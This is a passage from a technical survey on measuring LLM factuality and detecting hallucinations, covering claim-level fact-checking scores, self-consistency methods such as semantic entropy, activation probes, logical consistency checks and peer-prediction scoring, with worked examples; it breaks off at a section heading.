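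F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1@K is zero if no claim has support. Suppose the target, K, is 30 supported facts and a reply contains 20 claims. The checker finds support for 15 of them, evidence against 2, and no evidence either way for 3.

| Treatment of the three unsettled claims | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as errors | 15/20 = 75% | 15/30 = 50% | 0.60 |
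| Leave them out | 15/17 = 88% | 15/30 = 50% | 0.64 |

Leaving out the three claims amounts to assuming they are true as often as the other 17. If the other verdicts are right, the share of true claims is between 75% (all three false) and 90% (all three true).

The target K affects the score more than the unsettled claims do in this example. With K = 20 instead of 30, recall rises to 75%, and F1@K rises from 0.60 to 0.75 if the unsettled claims count as errors. Researchers usually set K from the replies they are comparing. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) used the median number of claims per reply, while *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of *supported* claims, which is normally lower. Either way, adding a model whose replies contain more claims can lower the other models' scores. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*,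 found that changing the set of models shifted F1@K by more than 0.1 for identical replies.

Amatya and colleagues retrained a small Llama model with five published methods for making models more factual. One method's biographies had the highest precision, 37%, but they averaged only 0.4 supported claims each and had a recall of about 2%.

Measuring recall creates the opposite problem, because it rewards padding. If the 20-claim reply gained 15 true but irrelevant claims, its precision would rise to 86% and its F1@K from 0.60 to 0.92. Amatya and colleagues found supported claims that did not address the prompt in about two fifths of the long replies. Removing the irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on more general requests.

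Recall also doesn't measure which facts are missing. Min and colleagues give a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but describes her exclusion from the line of succession without explaining how she got back into it and became queen. Fifteen facts about her wardrobe would improve the biography's recall without adding that explanation. All claims also have equal weight, so a wrong film title lowers a reply's score as much as a wrong drug dose.

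### Claims that the evidence does not settle

FActScore and SAFE were poorly suited to text that mixes facts with opinions or advice. Min and colleagues sampled 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity AI's biographies and found that five were subjective. Song and colleagues designed VeriScore to extract only *verifiable claims*, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. Their prompt includes up to three sentences before the one being split and one after, so that the model can replace pronouns as it extracts claims. Three people compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. SAFE had extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better".

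The filter worked well on fiction. VeriScore found about two verifiable claims per sentence in biographies but only 0.03 in short stories, or roughly one in a 34-sentence story. But even one claim can distort a score. If the only claim extracted from a story is that a lighthouse keeper lived in Kansas, a search will find no evidence for it and the story's precision will be zero. A checker that ignored fiction altogether would avoid this problem, but it would miss a real error in a historical novel.

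Many verifiable claims remain unsettled after a search. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against up to ten Google results each. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8% and left about 42% unsettled. One unsettled claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era. No search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the period, and settling the claim would take a historian or a much better search.

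Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged them with the unsettled claims into one "unsupported" category. Precision on these 320 claims is therefore 55%, but it would be 95% if the unsettled claims were left out. Valjakka and colleagues found the same confusion between absence and contradiction in the grading of short answers, though the gap is much wider here.

In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) kept the three verdicts separate. They had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with one on the American engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article to new subjects. In a random sample, the evidence supported 68.4% of claims, refuted 1.2% and was insufficient for 30.5%. They conclude that the model's main failure is "silence, not error".

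The figures don't support that conclusion, because an unsettled claim may well be false. The share of refuted claims stayed at or below 2% however far the articles were from Vannevar Bush, while the unsettled share rose from 4% after one link to 43% after six. The model may have stated many true but obscure facts that no page recorded, or it may have invented details that no page contradicted. Saeed and Razniewski write that the evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations. ChatGPT's fall from 80% to 16% in *FActScore* is ambiguous for a similar reason, since Wikipedia contains less information about obscure people.

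Searching more widely settles some claims that Wikipedia leaves open. Of ten claims sampled from GPT-5-mini's article on the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Wikipedia supported four and left six open. A selection of other websites supported five of those six. When Amatya and colleagues replaced web search with the subject's Wikipedia article, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed. This replacement had a bigger effect than any of the training methods they were testing.

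They also had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had already judged. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. A low score can therefore understate a model's accuracy. Both annotators thought that 24 of the 300 weren't claims, so the filter for verifiable content is imperfect.

### Splitting that changes the meaning

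Splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose the relation between them. One sentence that Song and colleagues discuss says that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker might confirm both the victory and the reputation without finding evidence that the victory strengthened the reputation. Keeping the sentence whole preserves the causal claim but makes it harder to find a page that supports all of it.

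Splitting a sentence into too many claims can also inflate its score. SAFE split a sentence calling Longwood House one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world into four claims, including "Longwood House is a place". If the evidence supports the two claims that are plain descriptions but neither of the superlatives, precision is 50%, while a checker that treated the sentence as one claim would give it zero. The splits also vary between runs. Amatya and colleagues ran the extraction twice and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the replies.

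In medicine, dropping an "if" clause from a claim can be dangerous. "If you are allergic to penicillin, do not take amoxicillin" is sound advice, but "do not take amoxicillin" is wrong for most people who need it. VeriScore's instructions are to ignore such advice altogether, though advice is often the most important part of a medical answer.

*MedScore* (2026) adapts the splitting step to medical answers. It keeps the conditions a claim depends on, such as an allergy, inside that claim and checks the claims against medical sources. It extracted up to three times as many valid claims as earlier methods, but its score still varied substantially with the splitting method, the collection of sources and the language model.

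Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, replaced the search with a database that links diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. They scored each claim by the paths that connect its concepts, and these scores matched clinicians' judgements considerably better than other methods' scores did. A path from a drug to a disease is good evidence that the two are related, but the database may not record the dose or the type of patient.

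Some claims would be hard to check even with better sources. *Decide less, communicate more* (2026) found that clinical experts had trouble connecting medical claims from social media to clinical trials, partly because the claims left out necessary details. For instance, "Vitamin D prevents colds" specifies neither a dose nor a group of patients, so one trial may seem to support it and another to refute it. Some of the experts' verdicts also depended on personal judgement. The paper recommends asking people what they mean before giving a verdict, which a program that scores finished text cannot do.

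### Conflicting and repeated evidence

Min and colleagues assumed that the passages in their source would not conflict. *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and calculates the probability that each claim is true given all the retrieved passages. Every claim starts with a probability of 50%, and a language model then estimates how strongly each passage supports or contradicts it.

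In FactReasoner's example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. If both passages are reliable, the weight is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for the claim being true and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for it being false. The probability that the claim is true is then 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. FactReasoner also allows a 1% chance that each passage is wrong, which raises the probability to 0.32. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises it to 0.59, and the claim then counts as supported.

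Marinescu and colleagues tested FactReasoner on 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels. With a large Llama model making the judgements, its estimate of a biography's precision was off by 11 points on average, compared with 16 for FActScore and 27 for VeriScore. Most of the gain came from sharing passages between claims, since a passage retrieved for one claim is often relevant to another. A version that gave each claim only its own passages was off by 23 points.

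A second test used 1,000 true claims, each with one supporting passage and one containing misinformation. FactReasoner labelled 88% of the claims correctly, FActScore 35% and VeriScore 6%. Because all the claims were true, a checker that accepted everything would have scored 100%. The result therefore shows that FactReasoner accepts more claims than the others when the evidence conflicts, but not that it can identify which passage is wrong.

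Repetition can also distort the calculation. Suppose three web pages support a false claim with probability 0.8 each, and one accurate page contradicts it with probability 0.9. The same arithmetic gives the false claim a probability of about 0.88. That would be reasonable if the three pages had independent information, but popular misconceptions spread because people copy them. FactReasoner lets users assign a lower reliability to some sources, but someone has to decide which ones.

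The choice of search query can bias the evidence towards a popular error. VeriScore uses the claim as the query, so a false claim is likely to match pages that repeat it. Saeed and Razniewski searched only for the subject's name, so that the model's article could not influence which evidence they found.

### Current systems

Newer systems are mostly designed to search less often and make fuller use of what they find. *VeriFastScore* (2025) replaces VeriScore's separate steps with one trained model that extracts and checks all the claims together. FIRE keeps searching until it can decide on a claim. FaStFact, according to *ElementCheck* (2026), skips some searches when the model is already confident and reads longer parts of documents, because the short extracts in search results often leave out what a checker needs.

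In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to manage the whole process. The model groups claims about the same person or thing. If it is confident about every claim in a group, it judges them from memory. Otherwise it searches once and writes a short note on the results, which it can use for the whole group. The table compares systems on FaStFact-Bench, a test with human labels. Macro-F1, scored out of 100, combines how well a checker identifies supported claims with how well it identifies unsupported ones. The number of searches is an average over this test and another.

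| Checker | Searches per reply | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6% |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 69.3 | 48.1% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4% |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3% |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1% |

EAVer did best while searching far less than the older systems, but it still accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims. Claude Opus 4.8 did nearly as well without searching, so a strong model's memory is evidently good enough for many of these claims. But relying on memory brings back the weakness of an LLM judge without evidence, because EAVer may never search for evidence about a false claim that it confidently classifies as true.

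Human agreement sets a rough ceiling on these scores. In *Truth in Contrast* (2026), two people with web access labelled 109 claims from English biographies and agreed on 88.1%. GPT-5.6-luna's labels matched the human ones on 75.7%. The sample covers only eight biographies, but it suggests checkers can still improve on simple factual text. In *Truth or Mirage?*, Scirè, Bejgu and colleagues (2026) set the harder task of deciding whether a whole text is factual. They made the false texts by altering claims from Wikipedia. GPT-4o, now an old model, reached at most 60% accuracy.

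### Evidence that changes

A verdict depends on the date of the search as well as the source. If a model names a company's chief executive in March and she resigns in April, a check in May may label the claim false even though it was true in March. Researchers can avoid this by putting dates into the claims and saving the pages they used. Saeed and Razniewski describe their articles as a snapshot from January to March 2026 and warn that their verdicts may shift as Wikipedia changes.

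Models' output can also become evidence. Saeed and Razniewski published GPT-5-mini's articles on a public website, with a prominent warning that they may contain fabrications. A checker that searches the open web could retrieve one of these articles and use it to confirm the same claim in another GPT-5-mini reply. The two would agree because the same model wrote both, and an invented detail would pass as a supported fact. Restricting the search to older pages or selected sites reduces this risk, but leaves more claims about recent or obscure subjects unsettled.

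### When support stands in for truth

Checking a claim against retrieved evidence measures whether a chosen body of evidence supports it. Liu and colleagues call this evidence the reference world. In a web search, the search engine chooses much of it. Support is a good substitute for truth when the sources are accurate and independent of the model, and the claim is simple enough for a passage to confirm directly. Claims about well-known people's birthplaces, the offices they held and the dates of events in their lives usually meet these conditions.

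A source's failure to mention a claim is evidence against it only if the source would probably have recorded the fact. Perplexity AI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the actress Julia Faye's notable films, but Wikipedia's page on the film doesn't mention her and her own page doesn't mention the film, which is fairly strong evidence against the claim. Perplexity AI also wrote that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated money to charities. His Wikipedia page mentions no donations, but many people make donations that no encyclopedia records. Min and colleagues put both claims in the same category of error.

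Searching for evidence fails on disputed questions and forecasts for the same reason that comparing claims with training data does. A search can find pages that support nearly any familiar explanation of the fall of the western Roman Empire. In the spring of 2020, pages about earlier vaccines would have counted against a correct forecast of a COVID-19 vaccine within the year.

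## Testing whether a model agrees with itself

When a search doesn't settle whether a claim is true, a checker can still sample more answers from the model and see whether they agree. This method needs no documents, so it works for claims about obscure people and for forecasts, but it misses mistakes that the model repeats.

### Comparing a reply with other replies

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, built a checker on this idea that needs nothing but the model's text. It collects N more replies to the same prompt (20 in their experiments) and compares each sentence of the original reply with each new reply. They tried five ways of making the comparison. In one of them, a language model reads a new reply and answers whether it supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average:

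S = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N

If 5 of 20 new biographies of Kyunghyun Cho support the claim that he was a Go champion, the claim scores 0.75, the fraction that do not support it.

A high score doesn't always indicate an error. A new biography that happens to leave out Cho's employer does not support the claim that he works at New York University, but it doesn't contradict it either. Another version of SelfCheckGPT uses an entailment model and turns its scores for contradiction (z_c) and entailment (z_e) into a probability of contradiction:

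exp(z_c) / (exp(z_c) + exp(z_e))

The formula drops the "neutral" label, so the score for the biography that doesn't mention an employer depends on which of two unsuitable labels fits it slightly better.

To test the method, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, and labelled all 1,908 sentences by hand. Of these, 27% were accurate, 33% contained some false information, and 40% had nothing to do with the real subject. They reported that SelfCheckGPT found the false sentences considerably better than measures based on the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to its own words. These passages suited the method because GPT-3 had made up some of them entirely, and a model rarely repeats an entirely invented biography when asked about the same person again.

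Twenty extra replies take a lot of computation, so Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) tried using only one in *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*. They had a GPT-3 model answer a question normally, then answer it again after an opening such as "I am not sure but it could be" or "It must be". Correct answers stayed the same 83–90% of the time and wrong ones 33–48%, depending on the opening and the questions. Oddly, whether the opening expressed doubt or certainty made little difference.

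On questions from Google searches, the "not sure" opening left 90% of correct answers and 43% of wrong ones unchanged. A checker that flagged every changed answer would therefore catch 57% of the errors and wrongly flag 10% of the correct answers. This would be a useful warning that requires only one extra reply, but it would miss the other 43% of errors.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to measure how much a model's answers vary in meaning alone. They sampled ten answers to each question and sorted them into clusters, putting two answers together if each entailed the other in the context of the question. They then calculated the entropy of the clusters:

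SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

p(c) is the probability of cluster c, and the sum runs over all clusters. The standard version calculates p(c) from the probabilities the model assigns to its answers. When only the model's text is available, a simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each cluster, and it performed about as well.

Suppose someone asks a model when a small-town library opened. Seven of its ten answers give 1911, two give 1912 and one gives 1921. The simpler version yields

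−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Entropy is measured in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten different years would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the highest possible value for ten answers. If all ten answers give 1911, there is one cluster with a probability of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the lowest possible value. It would still be 0 if the library had really opened in 1931, because the formula uses only the sizes of the clusters. For the same reason, an entropy of 0.80 is equally compatible with 1911 being right, 1921 being right, or all three years being wrong.

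Farquhar and colleagues say they do not expect their method to find misconceptions that a model learned from its training data and repeats every time.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Ordinary entropy, which treats every wording as a different answer, reached 0.691. A method that shows the model its own answers and asks whether the main one is true reached 0.698.

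Clustering by meaning requires judgement about which differences matter. When LLaMA 2 answered a question about the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, some answers gave 1 October 1998 and others only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the two kinds of answer in separate clusters and flagged a correct answer.

### Recent tests

These results are dated because the models they used are several generations old. Later tests have produced lower scores. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) applied SelfCheckGPT with 12 newer open models. *BEACON* (Bera, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy and simplified versions of SelfCheckGPT on one older model, and *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) measured agreement between five answers from very small models.

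| Test | Models | Method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | 12, from 3.8 to 72 billion parameters | SelfCheckGPT | 0.54 (TruthfulQA), 0.56 (HaluBench) |
| Bera and colleagues | Mistral-7B | SelfCheckGPT-style comparison | 0.58 |
| Bera and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Semantic entropy | 0.60 |
| Cherif | 4, from 1.5 to 3 billion parameters | Agreement between answers | 0.64 |

Since random scores give 0.50, none of these helps much in deciding whether to believe an answer. In Cherif's test, semantic entropy even tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

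None of the three repeats the 2024 experiment closely enough to overturn it. Bera and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its similarity score against a reference answer was at least 0.85, which can penalise a correct answer that adds detail. Cherif had only 600 answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used collections of already labelled answers that the 12 models do not seem to have written, so the test may have measured whether a model agreed with somebody else's answers.

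The older scores may also be too high. *Self-Attention as Transport* (Dahlem, Maniloff and Misiura, 2026) cites research in which measuring answer length alone worked as well as complex detectors under standard automatic grading. Farquhar and colleagues checked their automatic labels against human ones, but a user who applies semantic entropy to a new model and new questions has little reason to expect an AUROC near 0.79.

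Combining signals may help. Bera and colleagues trained a classifier on 31 measurements, including agreement across paraphrases and agreement between a quick answer and a reasoned one, and reached an AUROC of 0.81. But when they trained and tested it on one question set at a time, it scored between 0.54 and 0.75. The share of wrong answers ranged from 27% to 85% across the seven sets, so part of the higher figure probably comes from recognising which set a question belonged to. The classifier did poorly on questions with no answer, which they attribute to Mistral consistently inventing one.

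Long replies add a difficulty because a model treats what it has already written as given. Once a biography calls Cho a Go champion, a sentence about his tournament victories follows naturally. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured semantic entropy on unsupported claims in long replies from four Qwen3 models. It was 28–34% lower for claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than for the first claim in the run. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims (10,900 against 2,858). The comparison includes only unsupported claims, so semantic entropy could still distinguish the later ones from true claims if true claims scored even lower, but the margin would be smaller.

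### Errors that survive rewording

A model may repeat a wrong answer ten times and then get the question right when someone words it differently. Kim and colleagues, who use "confabulation" in a different sense from Farquhar's team, based a *re-elicitation test* on this possibility. They took short factual questions with known answers and asked a model each one in up to 30 paraphrases that added no hints. They also varied the instructions and the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They labeled each question according to the pattern of answers.

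| Answer to the original wording | Answers under the other conditions | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Any | Not a hallucination |
| Not correct | Correct at least once | Semantic illusion |
| Not correct | Never correct, and the model expresses doubt at least once under some condition | Expressed uncertainty |
| Wrong, without doubt | Always wrong, without doubt | Confabulation |

Kim and colleagues ran the test on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the failed questions were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the instructions also told the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. Most of the persistent errors were therefore on questions where the model would express uncertainty when instructed to. A question is labeled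 as expressed uncertainty if the model expresses it even once under any condition, so the models may still have given a confident wrong answer most of the time.

About ten paraphrases were enough to give stable labels, which agreed with the labels from all 30 at a kappa of around 0.8. But the labels do not always match the definition of hallucination as a confident error. If a model answers "I don't know" to the original wording and gets a paraphrase right, this meets the formal definition of a semantic illusion, even though the model said nothing false.

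Kim and colleagues' interpretation of semantic illusions is also open to doubt, because they take one correct answer to show that the model can reach the relevant knowledge, and a model could get one right by luck. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma was right on only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%. A model that guessed independently each time, with a 10% chance of success, would have a 96% chance of being right at least once in 30 attempts. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not give the answer away, but this does not rule out lucky guesses.

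### What 14 methods detected and corrected

Kim and colleagues used these labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The methods were given only the original questions. The table shows averages for the methods that use a measure of uncertainty. Its second and fourth rows use the labels that included the "I don't know" instruction, which count only the most persistent errors as confabulations.

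| Result | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors missed, answer-only labels | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, labels with "I don't know" | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected, answer-only labels | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, labels with "I don't know" | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

These methods were best at finding cases in which the model would admit doubt, and a reader could often find those by asking the model. They missed half of the stubborn confabulations and corrected almost none. Of the 14 methods, only those that used outside knowledge corrected a meaningful share of confabulations, about 20%, and even they corrected semantic illusions more often.

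The miss rates varied widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of 21 to 34 percentage points between methods. The stubborn confabulations were only 4% of the errors. Miss rates are also measured only on wrong answers, so a method that flagged every answer, right or wrong, would have a miss rate of zero.

Kim and colleagues also compared methods by where they look for uncertainty. Methods that check the model's wording for doubt were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and, as one would expect, worst at detecting confabulations, which contain no expression of doubt. Methods that compare several answers were best at correcting semantic illusions. Methods that use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, detected more confabulations than either of the other groups, which supports using activations to find persistent errors. But each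 group contained only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to two groups, so one unusually good method could account for much of the difference.

### Probes of internal activations

The usual tool for reading activations is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train separately from the model. They collect answers that they know to be right or wrong and record the model's activations for each one as a list of numbers, h. They then fit a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, so that

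P(hallucination) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

is high for the wrong answers and low for the right ones. After training, a probe needs only one pass through the model, with no extra replies to compare.

In Hussain and Kantarcioglu's tests, SAPLMA, a simple probe from 2023, had an average AUROC of 0.71 on TruthfulQA and 0.88 on HaluBench, far above SelfCheckGPT on the same questions. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on retrieved documents, SAPLMA scored 0.46 with the main model, no better than chance.

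A probe can also learn a shortcut. The prompts in HaluEval, a popular test, contained both the correct answer and the hallucinated one. Hussain and Kantarcioglu reached an AUROC of 0.98 on it by comparing the wording of the two answers, without using the model. Their probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on these prompts but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely. Their main table also lists an AUROC of 0.77 for comparing the wording on HaluBench, although elsewhere they describe this method as no better than chance there. Some of the probes' success on HaluBench may therefore come from wording too.

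Probes often fail on new kinds of question. In a test of how well probes transfer, DRIFT scored 0.80 on HaluBench after training on it, but only 0.60 on TruthfulQA and 0.52 on RAGTruth. After training on medical questions, it scored 0.33 on HaluBench, which means it ranked correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones about two times in three. Farquhar and colleagues had also found that a trained probe did worse when questions differed from those it was trained on, and they gave this as a reason to prefer a method that needs no training.

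The need for known answers is a more serious obstacle for probes than for semantic entropy, because researchers cannot build a probe without labels but need reference answers only to test semantic entropy. A theoretical result suggests that such labels are hard to avoid. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) considers a detector that sees only examples of correct statements and can question the model without limit. The paper proves that detecting hallucinations is then equivalent to a classic problem in which a learner must identify a language from its valid sentences alone.

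That problem is often impossible to solve, because every valid sentence of a small language may also be valid in a larger one. The learner never sees a sentence marked as invalid, so it has no evidence that the larger language is wrong. With labelled examples of incorrect statements, reliable detection becomes possible in theory. Nobody can supply such labels for open questions, so a probe for those questions has to be trained on settled ones, and this kind of transfer often fails.

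### Logical checks on questions with no answer yet

A checker can also ask related questions and see whether the answers are consistent. In "Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" (2023), Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed this for tasks where people cannot judge a model's answers directly. They found that a strong chess program could give opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 sometimes forecast a worse sports record for a later date than for an earlier one, although a record can only improve.

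The simplest check on a forecast uses the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. Suppose that in the spring of 2020 a model gave a 70% chance that regulators would authorise a COVID-19 vaccine by the end of the year, and in a separate conversation gave a 50% chance that they would not. Let p be the right probability of authorisation, given what people knew at the time. The two forecasts are then wrong by a total of

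|0.7 − p| + |0.5 − (1 − p)| = |0.7 − p| + |p − 0.5| ≥ 0.2

So at least one forecast is off by 10 percentage points or more, whatever p is. The check proves this months before the outcome and without a reference answer, but it does not show which forecast is worse.

Passing the check proves much less. A model that gave a 1% chance of authorisation and a 99% chance of no authorisation would pass and still be badly wrong. So would a model that answers 50% to every question. More checks would catch some of these errors. For example, the model that always answers 50% would give three candidates for one office probabilities that add up to 150%. Another check is that a vaccine by December 2020 cannot be more likely than a vaccine by December 2021. But no number of checks can guarantee that a forecast is right, because many sets of probabilities obey all the rules.

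Paleka and colleagues extended this work in "Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" (2024), measuring inconsistency by the risk-free profit a trader could make from it. In the vaccine example, the model would pay 70p for a ticket that pays £1 if regulators authorise a vaccine, and 50p for one that pays £1 if they don't. A trader could sell the model both tickets for £1.20, pay out £1 whatever happened and keep 20p. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not).

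This correlation makes consistency a useful early sign of a forecaster's quality, but it could disappear if developers trained models to pass the checks. A model could pass the negation check every time by answering one question and subtracting that probability from 1 to answer its negation, without improving the original forecast.

Logical checks also apply to disputed questions, because they can detect a contradiction without settling the dispute. If a model agrees in one conversation that invasions were the main cause of the fall of the western Roman Empire, and in another that the main cause was a shortage of tax revenue, at least one of its answers is wrong. A model that always names the same cause passes the check, but it may have learned only one school's view.

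### When different answers are all acceptable

Ten short stories written in reply to the same request would normally fall into ten clusters, with an entropy of 2.30 nats. Ten different guesses at when the library opened would get the same score, but only the guesses suggest that the model doesn't know the answer, because at most one of them can be right.

Statisticians distinguish uncertainty caused by missing information from variation that would remain even with full information. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate the two, but expect that doing so would improve their approach. They ran into the problem when they applied semantic entropy to biographies GPT-4 had written of 21 people. When they had the model rewrite a sentence, it might describe the person's family one time and profession the next. The new sentences had different meanings but did not contradict each other.

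To solve this, they split the biographies into 150 claims, had a model write narrower questions that each claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. Narrow questions help because two different answers to "What was her profession?" are more likely to conflict than two different sentences about her life. On these claims, semantic entropy did better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

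The same approach can separate variety from guessing in brainstorming. A chemist who asks a model ten times for a new battery material hopes for ten different suggestions. If she then picks one compound and asks ten times whether anyone has measured its conductivity, different answers suggest that the model is guessing. The wording of the question also matters. Ten different answers to "Name a cause of the Roman Empire's fall" can all be correct, but not if the question asks for the main cause.

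Narrower questions don't help with details that a writer is free to invent. If a request doesn't specify a lighthouse keeper's age, he can be 40 in one version of the story and 60 in another, and neither is a mistake. If he is 40 in the first chapter and 60 a week later in the same story, that is probably an error, but comparing the story with nine other versions would not reveal it.

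## Scoring models by how well their answers predict one another

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time passes any test of self-agreement. Other models may not share its mistake, so a checker can ask them the same question and compare the answers. But their answers may be wrong too, and the checker has to decide how much to trust each model without knowing the right answer.

### Other models' answers as the reference

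Wei, Yao and colleagues (2024) propose FEWL (Factualness Evaluations via Weighting LLMs) in *Measuring and Reducing LLM Hallucination without Gold-Standard Answers*. The method measures how similar an answer is to those that several reference models give to the same question. It gives more weight to reference models that seem to know the subject.

FEWL estimates this knowledge from deliberate errors, because it is easier to write an answer that is surely wrong than one that is surely right. A language model writes 25 false answers to the question and a corrected version of each. For the question of what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, one false answer is that the seeds are poisonous, and its correction is that they pose no threat of poisoning. A reference model's expertise, r, is the similarity of its answer to the closest correction minus its similarity to the closest false answer.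 FEWL then turns the expertise of N reference models into weights that add up to 1:

λᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + … + exp(r_N))

Suppose one reference model's answer is that the seeds pass through the body harmlessly, and this answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the closest correction and 0.3 to the closest false answer. A second model's answer is that the seeds grow in the stomach, and its similarities are 0.4 and 0.7. Subtracting the second similarity from the first gives expertise scores of 0.5 and −0.3, which translate to weights of 0.69 and 0.31.

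FEWL also subtracts a "laziness penalty" for answers that would suit a neighbouring question. For example, "red, green and blue" is right for the primary colours of digital screens but wrong for those of traditional painting. The paper describes the penalty as a way to catch reference models that answer both questions identically, but the formula compares the graded answer with the reference models' answers to neighbouring questions.

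On 940 questions with GPT-4 as the reference, FEWL scored the correct answer above the hallucinated one 73.2% of the time, compared with 65.9% for plain similarity to a single GPT-4 answer and 50% for guessing. Equal weights gave 69.9% and weights calculated from the true labels gave 73.5%, so FEWL's label-free weights were close to the best possible. However, to save time, this test used several answers from one model as its references, so it doesn't show that the weights can identify the expert among different models. In a smaller but more relevant check on 100 questions, the expertise scores ranked three models in the same order as human graders did.

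Wei, Yao and colleagues also prove that FEWL gives the best model the highest expected score. The proof assumes that, once the best model's answer is known, the graded model's answer does not help predict a reference model's answer. Shared misconceptions break this assumption. If the best model answers that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, and both the graded model and the reference model answer Philadelphia, one model's error helps predict the other's. The weights can fail in the same case, since a model that gives Philadelphia as the correct answer may list Harrisburg among its deliberately false ones. Wei, Yao and colleagues concede that at least one reference model needs some expertise on the question. *ReasonerRank* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) ranks models against a consensus answer built from the most reliable ones, so its rankings should be just as vulnerable to an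 error that those models share.

### Peer prediction

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005 as a way to reward honest feedback that nobody can check. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapted a later version to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They score an answer by how much it helps predict other models' answers, without treating any model's answer as correct.

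Each round involves three roles. The *source* is the model whose answer is being scored, the *target* is another model that answered the same question, and the *expert* is a separate model, often a much smaller one. The expert first reads three earlier questions with both models' answers, labelled as the work of two students, Alice and Bob. It then reads the new question and Alice's answer, and a program calculates the probability that the expert assigns to Bob's actual answer. The program repeats the calculation with all of Alice's answers removed. The source's score is the difference between the logarithms:

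score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

Suppose the expert initially gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2. A source answer that raises this to 0.6 scores ln(0.6/0.2) = 1.10. An empty answer leaves it at 0.2 and scores 0, and a misleading answer that lowers it to 0.1 scores ln(0.1/0.2) = −0.69. Each model serves as the source for every other model, and its final score is the average.

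A source can score well without giving the same answer as the target. Qiu and colleagues point out that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. They add that a less informed source cannot help the expert predict a better informed target, but this doesn't follow from the formula. If the models are honest and the expert's probabilities are right, the expected score is the *mutual information* between the two answers, which is the same in both directions. With only two models, the less informed one would therefore have the same expected score as the better informed one, and the method could tell them apart only through errors in the expert's probabilities.

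### What the incentive theorem promises

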